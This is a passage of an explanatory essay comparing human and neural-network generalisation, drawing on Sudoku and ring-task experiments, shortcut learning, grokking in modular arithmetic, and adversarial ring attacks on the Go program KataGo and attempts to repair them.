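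### A puzzle strategy from one worked example

Nam and McClelland (2024), in *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback*, tested something closer to learning a rule. They recruited 271 adults with no experience of Sudoku and taught them one of its techniques, which is to place a digit in a cell when the rules allow it nowhere else in that cell's row or column. A tutorial took each person through a single puzzle without stating the general method. Participants then attempted 25 similar practice puzzles and received a detailed explanation after every mistake.

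Only 88 people, about a third, met the researchers' standard for having learned the technique. They learned it fast, and the researchers estimate that 55 per cent of them were using a successful strategy by the third practice puzzle and 94 per cent by the tenth.

These solvers then tried 64 puzzles, nearly all of which used different digits, moved the cell, or swapped rows and columns. New digits made no detectable difference. Switching between rows and columns slowed them by about a quarter at first, from 19.6 to 24.5 seconds, and may have slightly reduced their accuracy, but the effect soon faded. People who say machines can't generalise usually mean this kind of generalisation, which the solvers achieved after about ten feedback cycles.

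Most of the other participants noticed that two digits each appeared three times in the grid and guessed between them, which is right half the time. After 25 puzzles with explanations, many still guessed throughout the test, although a few found the technique late. None of the 40 people who had taken no algebra or geometry at high school became solvers. Mathematics lessons may teach this kind of reasoning, or people who already reason this way may take more mathematics.

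Practice scores were a poor guide to who had learned the method best. Among the consistent solvers, those who could clearly describe a valid method got 87 per cent of the practice puzzles right, while those whose descriptions were vague got 92 per cent. On the later puzzles, the clear describers got 95 per cent right and the vague ones 92 per cent.

### Variety and repetition

The choice of practice examples can determine whether people learn a rule. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, showed people a ring of seven pictures and seven numbers, with a copy of one picture in the centre. The correct answer was always the number three steps clockwise from the matching picture in the ring. People could discover this rule from the feedback or memorise the number that went with each picture.

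Everyone in the main experiment practised for 150 trials. One group of 30 people saw a new picture in the centre every time. Another group saw only three pictures, one of them 139 times, another 9 times and the last twice. Both groups did about equally well by the end of practice. But on new pictures, the group with varied practice scored 85.7 per cent and the group with repetitive practice scored 17.0 per cent, not far above chance. When the ring no longer contained the answer and people had to rely on memory, the varied group scored 7.3 per cent and the repetitive group scored 97.4 per cent. A repeat of the experiment with new participants gave the same pattern.

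Small transformers, the type of network used in language models, behaved nearly the same way. They scored close to 100 per cent on new cases after varied training and about 10 per cent after repetitive training. Their training used 640,000 examples, far more than the people were given, but they began with no prior knowledge.

People can therefore also fail to generalise after repetitive training. A person can receive 150 corrections and reach a high score without learning any rule, just as the two-weight network did when its only exercise was 2 + 3.

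When practice mixed varied and repeated pictures, about a third of people and 62 per cent of transformers learned both the rule and the individual answers. Only people benefited from seeing the varied examples first, which made them better at the rule without harming their memory for the repeated ones. (The paper's methods section labels the two orders the other way round, but its abstract and results agree.) Transformers lost whichever strategy they had learned first. Later learning can interfere with earlier learning in people too. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues had people and networks learn one task, then a second, then return to the first. When the tasks were similar, both learned the second more easily but did worse on their return to the first.

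### Expertise as a store of patterns

People may still rely on their memory of particular cases after years of varied practice. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) studied three players, from novice to master, who rebuilt chess positions after looking at them for five seconds. The pauses between placing pieces indicated which groups each player remembered as a unit. Research of that period estimated that a master stores about 50,000 such patterns, roughly the number of words a college-educated person knows.

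The psychologist Dennis Holding thought this was far too high. If players store relations, such as a pawn defending a bishop, one stored pattern can serve for both colours and for many places on the board. *Recall of random and distorted chess positions* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) tested his idea with mirror images. Swapping left and right preserves every attack and defence, and almost always leaves the position just as good for each side. Players who stored only relations should therefore remember mirrored positions as well as the originals.

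The 25 chess players, who ranged from strong amateurs to masters, remembered mirrored positions less well. A computer model that stored each pattern with its exact location had predicted this, with recall falling from 65 to 53 per cent. Earlier experiments by Pertti Saariluoma gave a similar result. Players could recall a board made up of quarters from four different games nearly as well as a real position if each quarter stayed in its usual place, but they did badly when the quarters changed places.

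In *Expert Chess Memory*, the same two researchers found that masters used much larger patterns than the master in the 1973 study had, and they extended the theory to include large stored structures called templates. Ruthenis also uses the word "templates" for what he thinks language models have instead of understanding. But the chess experiments tested memory for positions, which is only part of playing well. A master can rely on tens of thousands of stored patterns and still calculate what will happen in a position nobody has seen before. Similarly, evidence that a model relies on stored patterns would not rule out that it also has a more general ability.

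### Knowledge that goes unused

People often fail to apply something they know well. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) had students memorise three stories. In one of them, a general cannot send his whole army down any single road to a fortress because of mines, so he splits it into small groups that converge from all sides. Gick and Holyoak then asked the students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue it passed through. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they combine only at the tumour.

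When the researchers told students that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 found the solution. Without that hint, 3 of 15 did, and probably only one of those had used the story. Both groups remembered the story equally well. In another experiment, without the two irrelevant stories, 43 per cent found the solution before the hint and 76 per cent had found it by the end. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found that people without a hint did no better than people who had never read the story.

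Claude needed a similar prompt before it solved Sotala's sliding puzzle, so this weakness does not distinguish models from people.

According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), beginners in subjects such as statistics and programming often use one worked example as a guide to the next, but people make such connections much less often when the problems come from different fields and look unalike. Timing may matter too. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who had left a problem unsolved used a relevant clue they came across later, without anyone pointing it out. However, giving students the problem before the story did not help in Gick and Holyoak's work. About 35 per cent of those students found the solution after reading the story without a hint, against 41 per cent of those who read the story first.

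### Training that does not spread

Research on working memory, the ability to hold and update information in mind, gives little support for the idea that practice strengthens a general mental skill and so improves performance everywhere. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) review studies in which people improved greatly at the memory task they practised but not at very similar tasks they had not practised. This is surprising, because people with better working memory also tend to be better at reasoning.

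Thalmann and Schulz propose that practice on one task helps with another mainly when the two share content. Someone who learns the flute can use their knowledge of musical notes at the piano. Two memory tasks may make the same kind of mental demand without sharing such content.

They also describe cases in which people generalise badly because they prefer simple rules. In one experiment, people and rats learned equally well to sort images into two categories that depended on a combination of two features. On new images, the rats did about as well as before, but the people did much worse because they relied too much on rules. In other experiments, people who had to learn a curved relationship between two quantities treated it as a straight line. This preference helps in tasks that have a simple rule, such as the Sudoku and ring tasks, but causes errors in tasks that don't.

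### A standard for comparing machines with people

These experiments suggest what to expect of a person after a given amount of practice.

| Change between practice and test | Practice | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| New examples or symbols, with the same underlying rule | Tens to a few hundred varied examples with feedback | Those who learn the task lose little or no accuracy, but many people do not learn it |
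| The same kind of change, after repetitive practice | 150 trials, nearly all with one picture | Scores fall close to chance |
| The same idea in an unrelated field | One story, read and recalled | Most succeed with a hint and fewer than half without one |
| A different task that seems to need the same mental skill | Enough for large gains on the practised task | Little or no improvement |

The practice column leaves out the participants' earlier experience and schooling, so a fair test lets the model be pretrained too. Researchers also have to specify whether the human score includes everyone or only those who learned the task, because two-thirds of the participants in the Sudoku experiment did not learn it.

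By this standard, a model does worse than a person who has learned to solve a type of problem if it has practised thousands of varied examples of that type and still fails when only the names or digits change. But it does about as well as most people if it misses a connection between distant fields until someone points it out.

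## How a shortcut forms and why it can survive more feedback

In the ring task, repetitive practice left people and transformers with stored answers, because those answers were always right during practice. Shortcuts form for much the same reason. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted shape.

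A person would have sorted the stars and moons by shape. That rule fits the training pictures perfectly, but so does sorting by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. More pictures of the same kind could never show which rule the network had learned. The same problem occurs in photographs, where cows usually stand on grass, so a network can learn to detect grass instead of cows and then miss a cow on a beach. Similarly, a network can label an empty green hillside as grazing sheep.

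### How the easier feature wins

A network with two weights shows why training settles on the grass. Suppose it gives each photo a score of *u* × grass + *v* × shape. Grass is 1 if the photo contains any and −1 if not. Shape is a much fainter signal, because an untrained network has not yet learned to pick out a cow's outline, so it is 0.1 for a cow and −0.1 otherwise. In training, the two always agree. The network turns the score into a probability that the photo shows a cow, 1/(1 + e^−score), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that it gave to the right answer. With a step size of 1, each feedback cycle changes the weights as follows:

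change in *u* = (1 − *p*) × 1

change in *v* = (1 − *p*) × 0.1

Both weights start at zero, so *p* starts at 0.5. The first cycle raises *u* by 0.5 and *v* by 0.05, and the grass weight keeps growing ten times as fast as the shape weight. After about 100 cycles, *p* reaches 0.99, with *u* near 4.5 and *v* near 0.45, and grass accounts for 99 per cent of the score. If the network is shown a cow on a beach at this point, it gives a probability of about 1 per cent that there is a cow. Both weight changes are proportional to the remaining error, 1 − *p*, so each cycle now moves the weights only a fiftieth as far as the first did. Getting from 0.99 to 0.999 takes about 900 more cycles.

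This network could have learned to use shape. On photos with no background, it would reach 0.99 from shape alone in about 10,000 cycles. But when the photos include grass, the grass weight grows faster and removes the error that would have made the shape weight grow. The effect is stronger in a real network, because the layers that would learn to pick out shapes also learn from this shrinking error.

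Geirhos and colleagues say that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. They mention a related effect in animals. If an animal has learned that a flash of light predicts food, it sometimes fails to learn that a second, equally reliable signal predicts food too.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how far this preference for the easier feature goes. Each of their 50,000 training pictures joined a handwritten digit to a colour photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the picture. Four well-known types of image-recognition network all reached 100 per cent accuracy. Their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers swapped in digits from other pictures at random, but their answers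 and confidence hardly changed when the photographs were swapped instead. The networks had learned nothing useful from the cars and trucks, although a network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4 per cent right.

The researchers also proved that a network with one hidden layer behaves this way on a simple artificial dataset. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later made the idea of a simple feature more rigorous in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites a finding that larger networks rely even more on a misleading feature when it carries more signal than the intended one.

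However, a preference for simple features is often useful. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), it helps networks avoid fitting the peculiarities of their training examples. People also prefer simple rules, as the experiments on category learning showed. What counts as simple depends on the learner. For example, a convolutional network processes every part of a picture in the same way, so it could not easily have used position to tell stars from moons.

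### When feedback can correct a shortcut

Only photos in which grass and shape disagree can correct the cow network. On all the others, the shortcut and the intended rule give the same answer, so the feedback is the same whichever one the network uses. This means that the total number of feedback cycles matters less than the number that contain a conflict between the two. If a conflict occurs with probability *q* in each cycle, then *n* cycles contain *nq* conflicts on average, and the chance of meeting at least one is

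1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

| Chance of a conflict in each cycle | Number of cycles | Average number of conflicts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in a billion | 40 million | 0.04 | 3.9% |
| 1 in a billion | 56.6 million | 0.057 | 5.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3 | 95% |

AlphaZero played roughly 40 million games against itself, and KataGo, a later Go program, played 56.6 million. If a fault mattered in only one game in a billion, either program would probably finish training without playing a single game that could correct it. More feedback of the same kind would be a very slow remedy, since it would take about 3 billion games to make even one such game likely.

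Training on a conflict often doesn't remove the shortcut, either. In the two-weight network, the first beach cow produces a correction about 100 times as large as an ordinary photo does by that point in training. It lowers the grass weight by about 1 and raises the shape weight by about 0.1. But about 60 ordinary photos restore the network's confidence in grass. If one photo in a thousand contains a conflict, the network needs more than 200 conflicts, and so more than 200,000 cycles, before it gives a beach cow a 50% probability of being a cow. The ten conflicts in the first row of the table would leave the shortcut in place.

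A network can also memorise the cases in which a shortcut fails. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues combined a simple feature that carried no information in a tenth of cases with more complicated features that were always reliable. A network that relied on the simple feature alone would get 95 per cent right. Networks trained on only the complicated features scored 100 per cent on new cases, but when the simple feature was available too, they scored about 95 per cent and made no use of the complicated ones. Yet they got between 98 and 99.9 per cent of the training cases right, so they must have memorised most of those in which the simple feature failed.

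The experiment used artificial data and small networks, and the researchers do not claim that every form of training would produce this result. But it shows that a network can receive thousands of corrections to a shortcut and still keep it. More varied examples that conflicted with the shortcut would have been harder to memorise.

### The feedback in self-play

The board game Go is a good test of this argument because it has exact rules and a program can play as many games as its developers can afford to run. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

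KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses the network to search through possible continuations. The number of positions it examines, called visits, measures how hard it searches. Training adjusts the network's suggested moves to match the search results, and its estimated chance of winning to match who won. The network also learns to predict the opponent's next move and who will own each point on the board. A game of Go therefore provides much more feedback than the single pass-or-fail reward in RLVR.

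KataGo also gets far more practice than any person. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000 games, and KataGo's 56.6 million is about 300 times as many.

Training has made KataGo far stronger than any human player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates its rating at about 4,500 when it uses 512 visits a move, against 3,845 for the best human at the time. With that gap, the best human would expect to win about one game in 44. The estimate relies on a chain of comparisons between programs, but one of those programs, ELF OpenGo, had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

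Self-play seems to protect against shortcuts. If one copy of the program has a weakness, the other can exploit it and win, and training then corrects the weakness. Under idealised conditions, some forms of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

In practice, both copies have the same blind spots. If both evaluate a doomed group as safe, neither moves to capture it, the game ends as both predicted, and the feedback confirms the mistake. The frequency of conflicts, *q*, depends on how the program plays, so more self-play won't necessarily raise it. An opponent who looks for the fault can raise *q* from almost zero to almost one.

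### How a weak opponent beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained such an opponent over about a million games against fixed copies of KataGo. That was fewer than 2 per cent as many games as KataGo had played against itself, and the training used 14 per cent as much computing. Their first attack worked when KataGo played without search, because KataGo passed too early and lost on points. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped that attack completely, so they trained again and found a second one.

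In the second attack, the attacking program builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which wins the game. In one game that a Go expert analysed, KataGo was clearly ahead before move 10 and could have saved its ring at any time until move 189. The expert thought a player with a few months' experience might have found the saving moves. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of such a game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

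The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. KataGo lost less often with more search, but at 10 million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on high-end home hardware, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. The researchers also let KataGo search a billion continuations from each of five positions it could still have won, and it chose a losing move every time.

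The attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it ranked among beginners. It therefore beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than through general skill.

That weakness looks like a shortcut. Changing the colour of a single stone can break the ring without changing which groups live or die, yet many versions of KataGo then evaluate the board completely differently. David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the network evaluates a group's safety by a local method that fails on larger groups. For instance, a method that counted a group's free points by passing totals from stone to stone might count some points twice on a ring. He also says such rings are very rare in normal play, so this kind of error would almost never make KataGo lose a game against itself.

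People can use the same attack. A Go expert on the team learned it by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, the expert then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the same server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. The expert also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. These wins are stronger evidence of a general fault than the computer's wins, because they show that the attack doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves.

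The attacker also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, though it had never trained against either. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat those programs by normal play. People who learned the strategy did much better, and have used it to beat both programs and several others. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable. Separately trained programs apparently still had much the same blind spot after tens of millions of games.

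### Attempts at repair

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post about the attack, asked whether KataGo's concepts were almost right, with one or two faults that more training could fix, or whether it made a huge number of misjudgements that new attackers would keep finding. Attempts to repair KataGo provide some evidence.

Starting in December 2022, Wu had KataGo begin one in every 1,250 practice games from positions that contained rings. Wu chose many of these positions by hand, including pairs in which the same group had different numbers of free points. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1 per cent of games even without search, and with search it lost none of 400. If KataGo produced its usual amount of data per game, it played roughly 5 million games in those months, which suggests that only about 4,000 started from ring positions.

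As the conflict calculation would predict, a small number of well-chosen games made a correction that tens of millions of ordinary games had not. But the correction was narrow. After some further training, the attacker was winning again with a slightly different version of the ring, taking 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs more thoroughly and trained new attackers against each one. The first was Wu's repair, after KataGo had trained on ring positions for a year or more. The second ran for nine rounds, and in each round an attacker learned to beat the program and the program then trained against that attacker. About 18 per cent of the program's practice games were against the attacker, and the rest were self-play. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer,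 an image-processing network related to those in language models, and trained it from scratch by self-play. The new program played at roughly the level of the best human players when it searched heavily.

| Program | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any repair | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| KataGo in December 2023, after a year of ring positions | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
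| KataGo in May 2024, with positions from newer attacks added | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds against attackers | 59% | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | not reported | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Every repair made KataGo harder to attack, especially when it searched more. One new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing used for the nine-round program, beat that program in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits of search but only 4 per cent at 4,096. In each round, the program also learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95 per cent of the time. But it became weaker in ordinary play, losing about two-thirds of its games against the original KataGo.

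But every attacker in the table still wins by capturing a ring. The rings differ in size, position and the shape of the small group inside, but to a person these differences are subtle and don't really affect how hard the ring is to defend. Even after training on many versions, KataGo's ability to defend one kind of ring carried over poorly to the next. In the terms used earlier for addition, it seems to have learned a collection of templates for particular rings rather than a rule that covers them all.

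The researchers also found a fault unrelated to rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones for nothing, and the rules then forbid the move that would take one back. This puzzled the researchers because KataGo's network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves, and the gift would not help KataGo even if the move were legal. The attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but worked less well against deeper search. KataGo therefore has more than one or two isolated faults, but nearly all the reliable attacks are variations on the ring, so the evidence falls well short of showing the huge number of faults that the LessWrong reader feared.

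The transformer result also rules out convolution itself as the explanation, which many people had suspected because all the vulnerable programs seemed to use it. One person who had suggested this earlier conceded, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary of the work, that it was probably wrong. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program explores little when its opponent has the same strengths and judges positions the same way. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

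They still think a complete defence may be possible, because defending against any one attack takes little computing. In the nine-round contest, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Faster ways of finding attacks would therefore help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which searches, without training an opponent, for situations that an agent handles badly. Another option is to train against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar. In the repairs tested so far, adding conflicts worked for the cases added, but the learner may need a great many kinds of conflict before it learns what they have in common.

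### Blind spots in people

People have blind spots too. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before their attacker found it. Animals and people also take shortcuts when the feedback allows it. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by the colour of its walls but were in fact smelling the paint. Students who learn a chapter by rote can do better in a multiple-choice exam than students who try to understand it.

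People and machines both have blind spots, but they may differ in how many losses they need to correct one. KataGo's 14 losses to the same expert shouldn't count as a failure to learn, because its weights do not change between games. Its training after December 2022 is better evidence. It needed perhaps 4,000 games from ring positions to defend reliably against one attacker, and more than a year of such training did not protect it from close variants of the attack.

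Neither team measured how many losses a strong player needs to correct a comparable mistake, so it is unclear whether a person would need only a handful. Tseng and colleagues say that novices can easily learn the defence when someone tells them about it, but an explanation contains far more information than a lost game. Most players also never had this weakness, so their success does not show how quickly they would have corrected it.

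The closest human evidence is the Sudoku experiment, in which a third of participants learned the technique from about ten puzzles with feedback. People who correct a mistake may therefore need hundreds of times fewer examples than KataGo and generalise the correction better, but many people do not correct it at all.

People can also work around a blind spot that they cannot remove. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions appear to have different lengths. They still look unequal after someone has measured them, but that person can use a ruler instead of trusting the appearance. Similarly, a Go player who has lost one ring of stones can count the free points around the next one, however safe it looks. KataGo can check its initial evaluation by searching further, but it evaluates the positions it reaches with the same network, so it often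 detects the danger too late.

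## When memorised answers give way to a rule

A developer can add feedback by repeating cases the network has already seen or by supplying different ones. The repairs to KataGo suggest that different cases help far more. But repetition alone can lead a network to replace memorised answers with a rule. Researchers have studied this most closely in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

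Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. When a sum reaches 113, one subtracts 113, so 100 + 50 makes 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, few enough for researchers to train a network on some and test it on all the rest.

### Repeating the same sums

The first example came from division modulo 97. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all possible problems. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 weight updates, but did little better than chance on the other half until about 100,000. It took nearly a million updates to get almost all of the unseen problems right. The researchers named this late jump grokking.

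Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network learns when this happens. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 113, or about 3,830. Every update used all of them, so 40,000 updates delivered more than 150 million corrections. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 updates, its accuracy on the roughly 8,900 unseen sums climbed to nearly 100 per cent.

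The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so at first nothing indicates that 38 comes after 37. During training, it gives each number a place on a circle. With frequency *k*, the number *a* gets the angle 2π*ka*/113, so counting through all 113 numbers goes round the circle *k* times. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, and combines the angles of the two numbers with identities from school trigonometry, such as

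cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

This gives the angle for *a* + *b*, and going past the end of the circle has the same effect as subtracting 113. For each possible answer *c*, the network then calculates

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

A single frequency is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. The main network in the study used five frequencies and added up their scores. The scores for 100 + 50, with equal weight on each frequency, are as follows.

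| Frequency | Score for 37 (correct) | Score for 38 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Frequency 14 barely separates 45 from 37, but the sum of all five frequencies separates them widely. Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's calculation and confirmed that it depends on this procedure. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

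They also found that the network had begun to form the procedure long before its test scores rose. The network first memorised the training sums, then gradually built up the trigonometric procedure alongside the stored answers, and finally lost the stored answers. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only in that last phase. The weights therefore change gradually during grokking, even though the jump in accuracy is sudden.

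The network has learned a real rule, but it covers only these 113 numbers. Each number appears in about 34 training sums in first place and about 34 in second place, so the test consists of new pairings of numbers from training. The network has no symbols for 113 and 114, and to add modulo 115 it would need a new angle for almost every number. A person who understands clock arithmetic can switch immediately to a clock of a different size.

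Networks find related procedures for other tasks. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a transformer multiplies by turning multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier researchers missed this because they analysed the network with mathematics suited to addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a similar trigonometric procedure in image generators that learned to add from pictures.

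Repetition doesn't always produce a rule, though. Power and colleagues also trained networks to compute *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97. Even with 95 per cent of the cases in training, the networks memorised those cases but did not generalise to the rest within the 100,000 updates allowed.

### Why the rule can replace the stored answers

It is odd that the network changes at all once it gets every training sum right. In the cow example, learning nearly stopped when the error became small, and the shortcut survived. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that weight decay, the penalty on large weights, keeps these networks changing. Training then lowers the sum of two quantities:

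total loss = error on the training cases + *α* × ½ × (sum of the squared weights)

where *α* sets the strength of the penalty. A network that already gives the right answers can still reduce this total by giving them with equal confidence from smaller weights. Storing answers takes more weight with each additional case, while a rule already covers the new case and needs no more weight than before.

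Suppose storing each answer takes 1 unit of a network's resources and the rule takes 1,000. Storing the answers then takes fewer resources than the rule with 500 training cases, but four times as many with 4,000. The critical dataset size is the number of cases at which the two take equal resources, here 1,000. Real requirements do not add up this neatly. Repeating the training cases strengthens the stored answers if the dataset is smaller than the critical size, but if it is larger, repetition gives training time to find the rule and discard the answers.

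The delay occurs only if the rule is also slower to learn than the memorised answers. In a simplified simulation, Varma and colleagues removed one condition at a time. When the rule was as quick to learn as the answers, performance on new cases improved from the start. When the rule needed larger weights than memorisation to produce the same output, it never took over.

They then tested this argument in real networks. To measure how large the weights must be to memorise answers, they trained networks on sums with random answers, which no rule could produce. These networks needed larger weights as the number of sums grew, while networks that used the trigonometric procedure did not.

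They also used the theory to predict an effect nobody had reported, that a network that has learned the rule will go back to memorising if training continues on a small enough subset of the same sums. It did, and accuracy on the sums outside the subset fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero. The fall happened over a narrow range of subset sizes, whatever the strength of weight decay. Further feedback can therefore make a network lose a rule even when, as here, all of it is accurate and consistent with that rule.

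The theory allowed for a mixture of the two methods near the critical size. The researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums each, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size, and at least six ended up with middling accuracy on unseen sums. Their estimate for addition modulo 113 is therefore below about 12 per cent of all possible sums.

More repetition can make up for missing cases, but the amount needed rises steeply as cases are removed. Power and colleagues measured this on another task, combining rearrangements of five objects. When training included around 25 to 30 per cent of the cases, removing one percentage point increased the time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, a network with five percentage points fewer cases would need five to eight times as many updates.

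Varma and colleagues say their explanation is incomplete, because grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay, as it did in the first example of modular division. They suspect that ordinary training also favours efficient solutions, though more weakly than weight decay does. They also point out that modular arithmetic offers only two kinds of solution, an efficient rule and inefficient memorisation. Most real tasks offer many others, such as shortcuts and templates. A template that covers a thousand problems is much more efficient than a thousand stored answers, so a network trained on such tasks could settle on templates and never learn the rule.

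### What the delay depends on

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced delayed generalisation, or grokking, on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the arithmetic tasks where it usually appears. They attribute the delay to a mismatch in how training and test performance depend on the overall size of the weights. Weights that start out very large let a network memorise quickly, but weight decay then takes a long time to shrink them to the size at which the network generalises, so the delay is not a sign of deeper learning.

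In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) describe a race between memorising and generalising. They trained small transformers of many sizes on half of all division problems modulo various primes. To measure how long memorisation alone takes, they also trained the same networks on equally large sets of random answers. The smallest networks neither memorised nor generalised. Somewhat larger ones generalised without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise everything. The largest memorised first and generalised later.

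The time to memorise depended mainly on how much of a network's capacity the data filled. By the researchers' fitted formula, a dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes to memorise, and one that fills half takes about 3,100. Their measurements predicted only roughly where the delay would begin. But they also predicted that primes above about 168 would provide enough data that no size of network would show the delay consistently, and at 197 and 199 none did. Adding cases can therefore remove the delay as well as make the rule worth learning.

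Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, to measure how much language models can memorise. They found that GPT-style models store about 3.6 bits per weight. On real text, the models memorised until they reached this capacity, then began to replace details of particular passages with general patterns. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) also reports a threshold in the amount of data, above which models gradually shift towards generalising.

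By that estimate, a model with 8 billion weights can store about 29 billion bits. Its 15 trillion training tokens contain about 45 trillion bits, at the 3 bits per token that Ord estimated for most of pretraining. The model therefore cannot have memorised more than about 1/1,500 of its training text. This rules out plain memorisation as the main explanation for what such models can do, but not a large collection of templates, which would also compress the text.

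### A rule that reaches only some facts

A network that learns a rule may apply it to only some of what it knows. Wang, Yue and colleagues tested this with invented facts in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). One task was composition, in which the network joins two facts. For example, given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", it should work out when Barack's wife was born.

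The researchers created 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The training material included all 40,000 facts, but two-step conclusions from only 95 per cent of them. After about 14,000 updates, the network got over 99 per cent of its training material right but at most 9 per cent of new conclusions from the same facts. With about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of these new conclusions right too. After 2 million updates, it still scored zero on conclusions from the remaining 5 per cent of facts, which it had seen only on their own.

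A second task was comparison, such as deciding which of two people is older. Here grokking produced a rule that also worked for facts the network had never used in a comparison during training.

Wang and colleagues traced this difference to where the network stores its facts. A transformer processes its input through a series of layers, eight in this case. In the composition task, the lower layers look up the first fact and the upper layers look up the second. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of each fact, but training stored copies there only of facts that it used as a second step. In the comparison task, the lower layers look up both facts at the same time, so one copy is enough.

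More training on the same material cannot supply the missing copies, because the network already answers everything in it correctly. The ratio of two-step conclusions to facts mattered more than the amount of data. With 18 conclusions per fact instead of about seven, the network reached 96.7 per cent accuracy on new conclusions before it had finished learning the training set. Enlarging the dataset at the same ratio did not affect how far the network generalised, or how soon it did so after fitting the training set.

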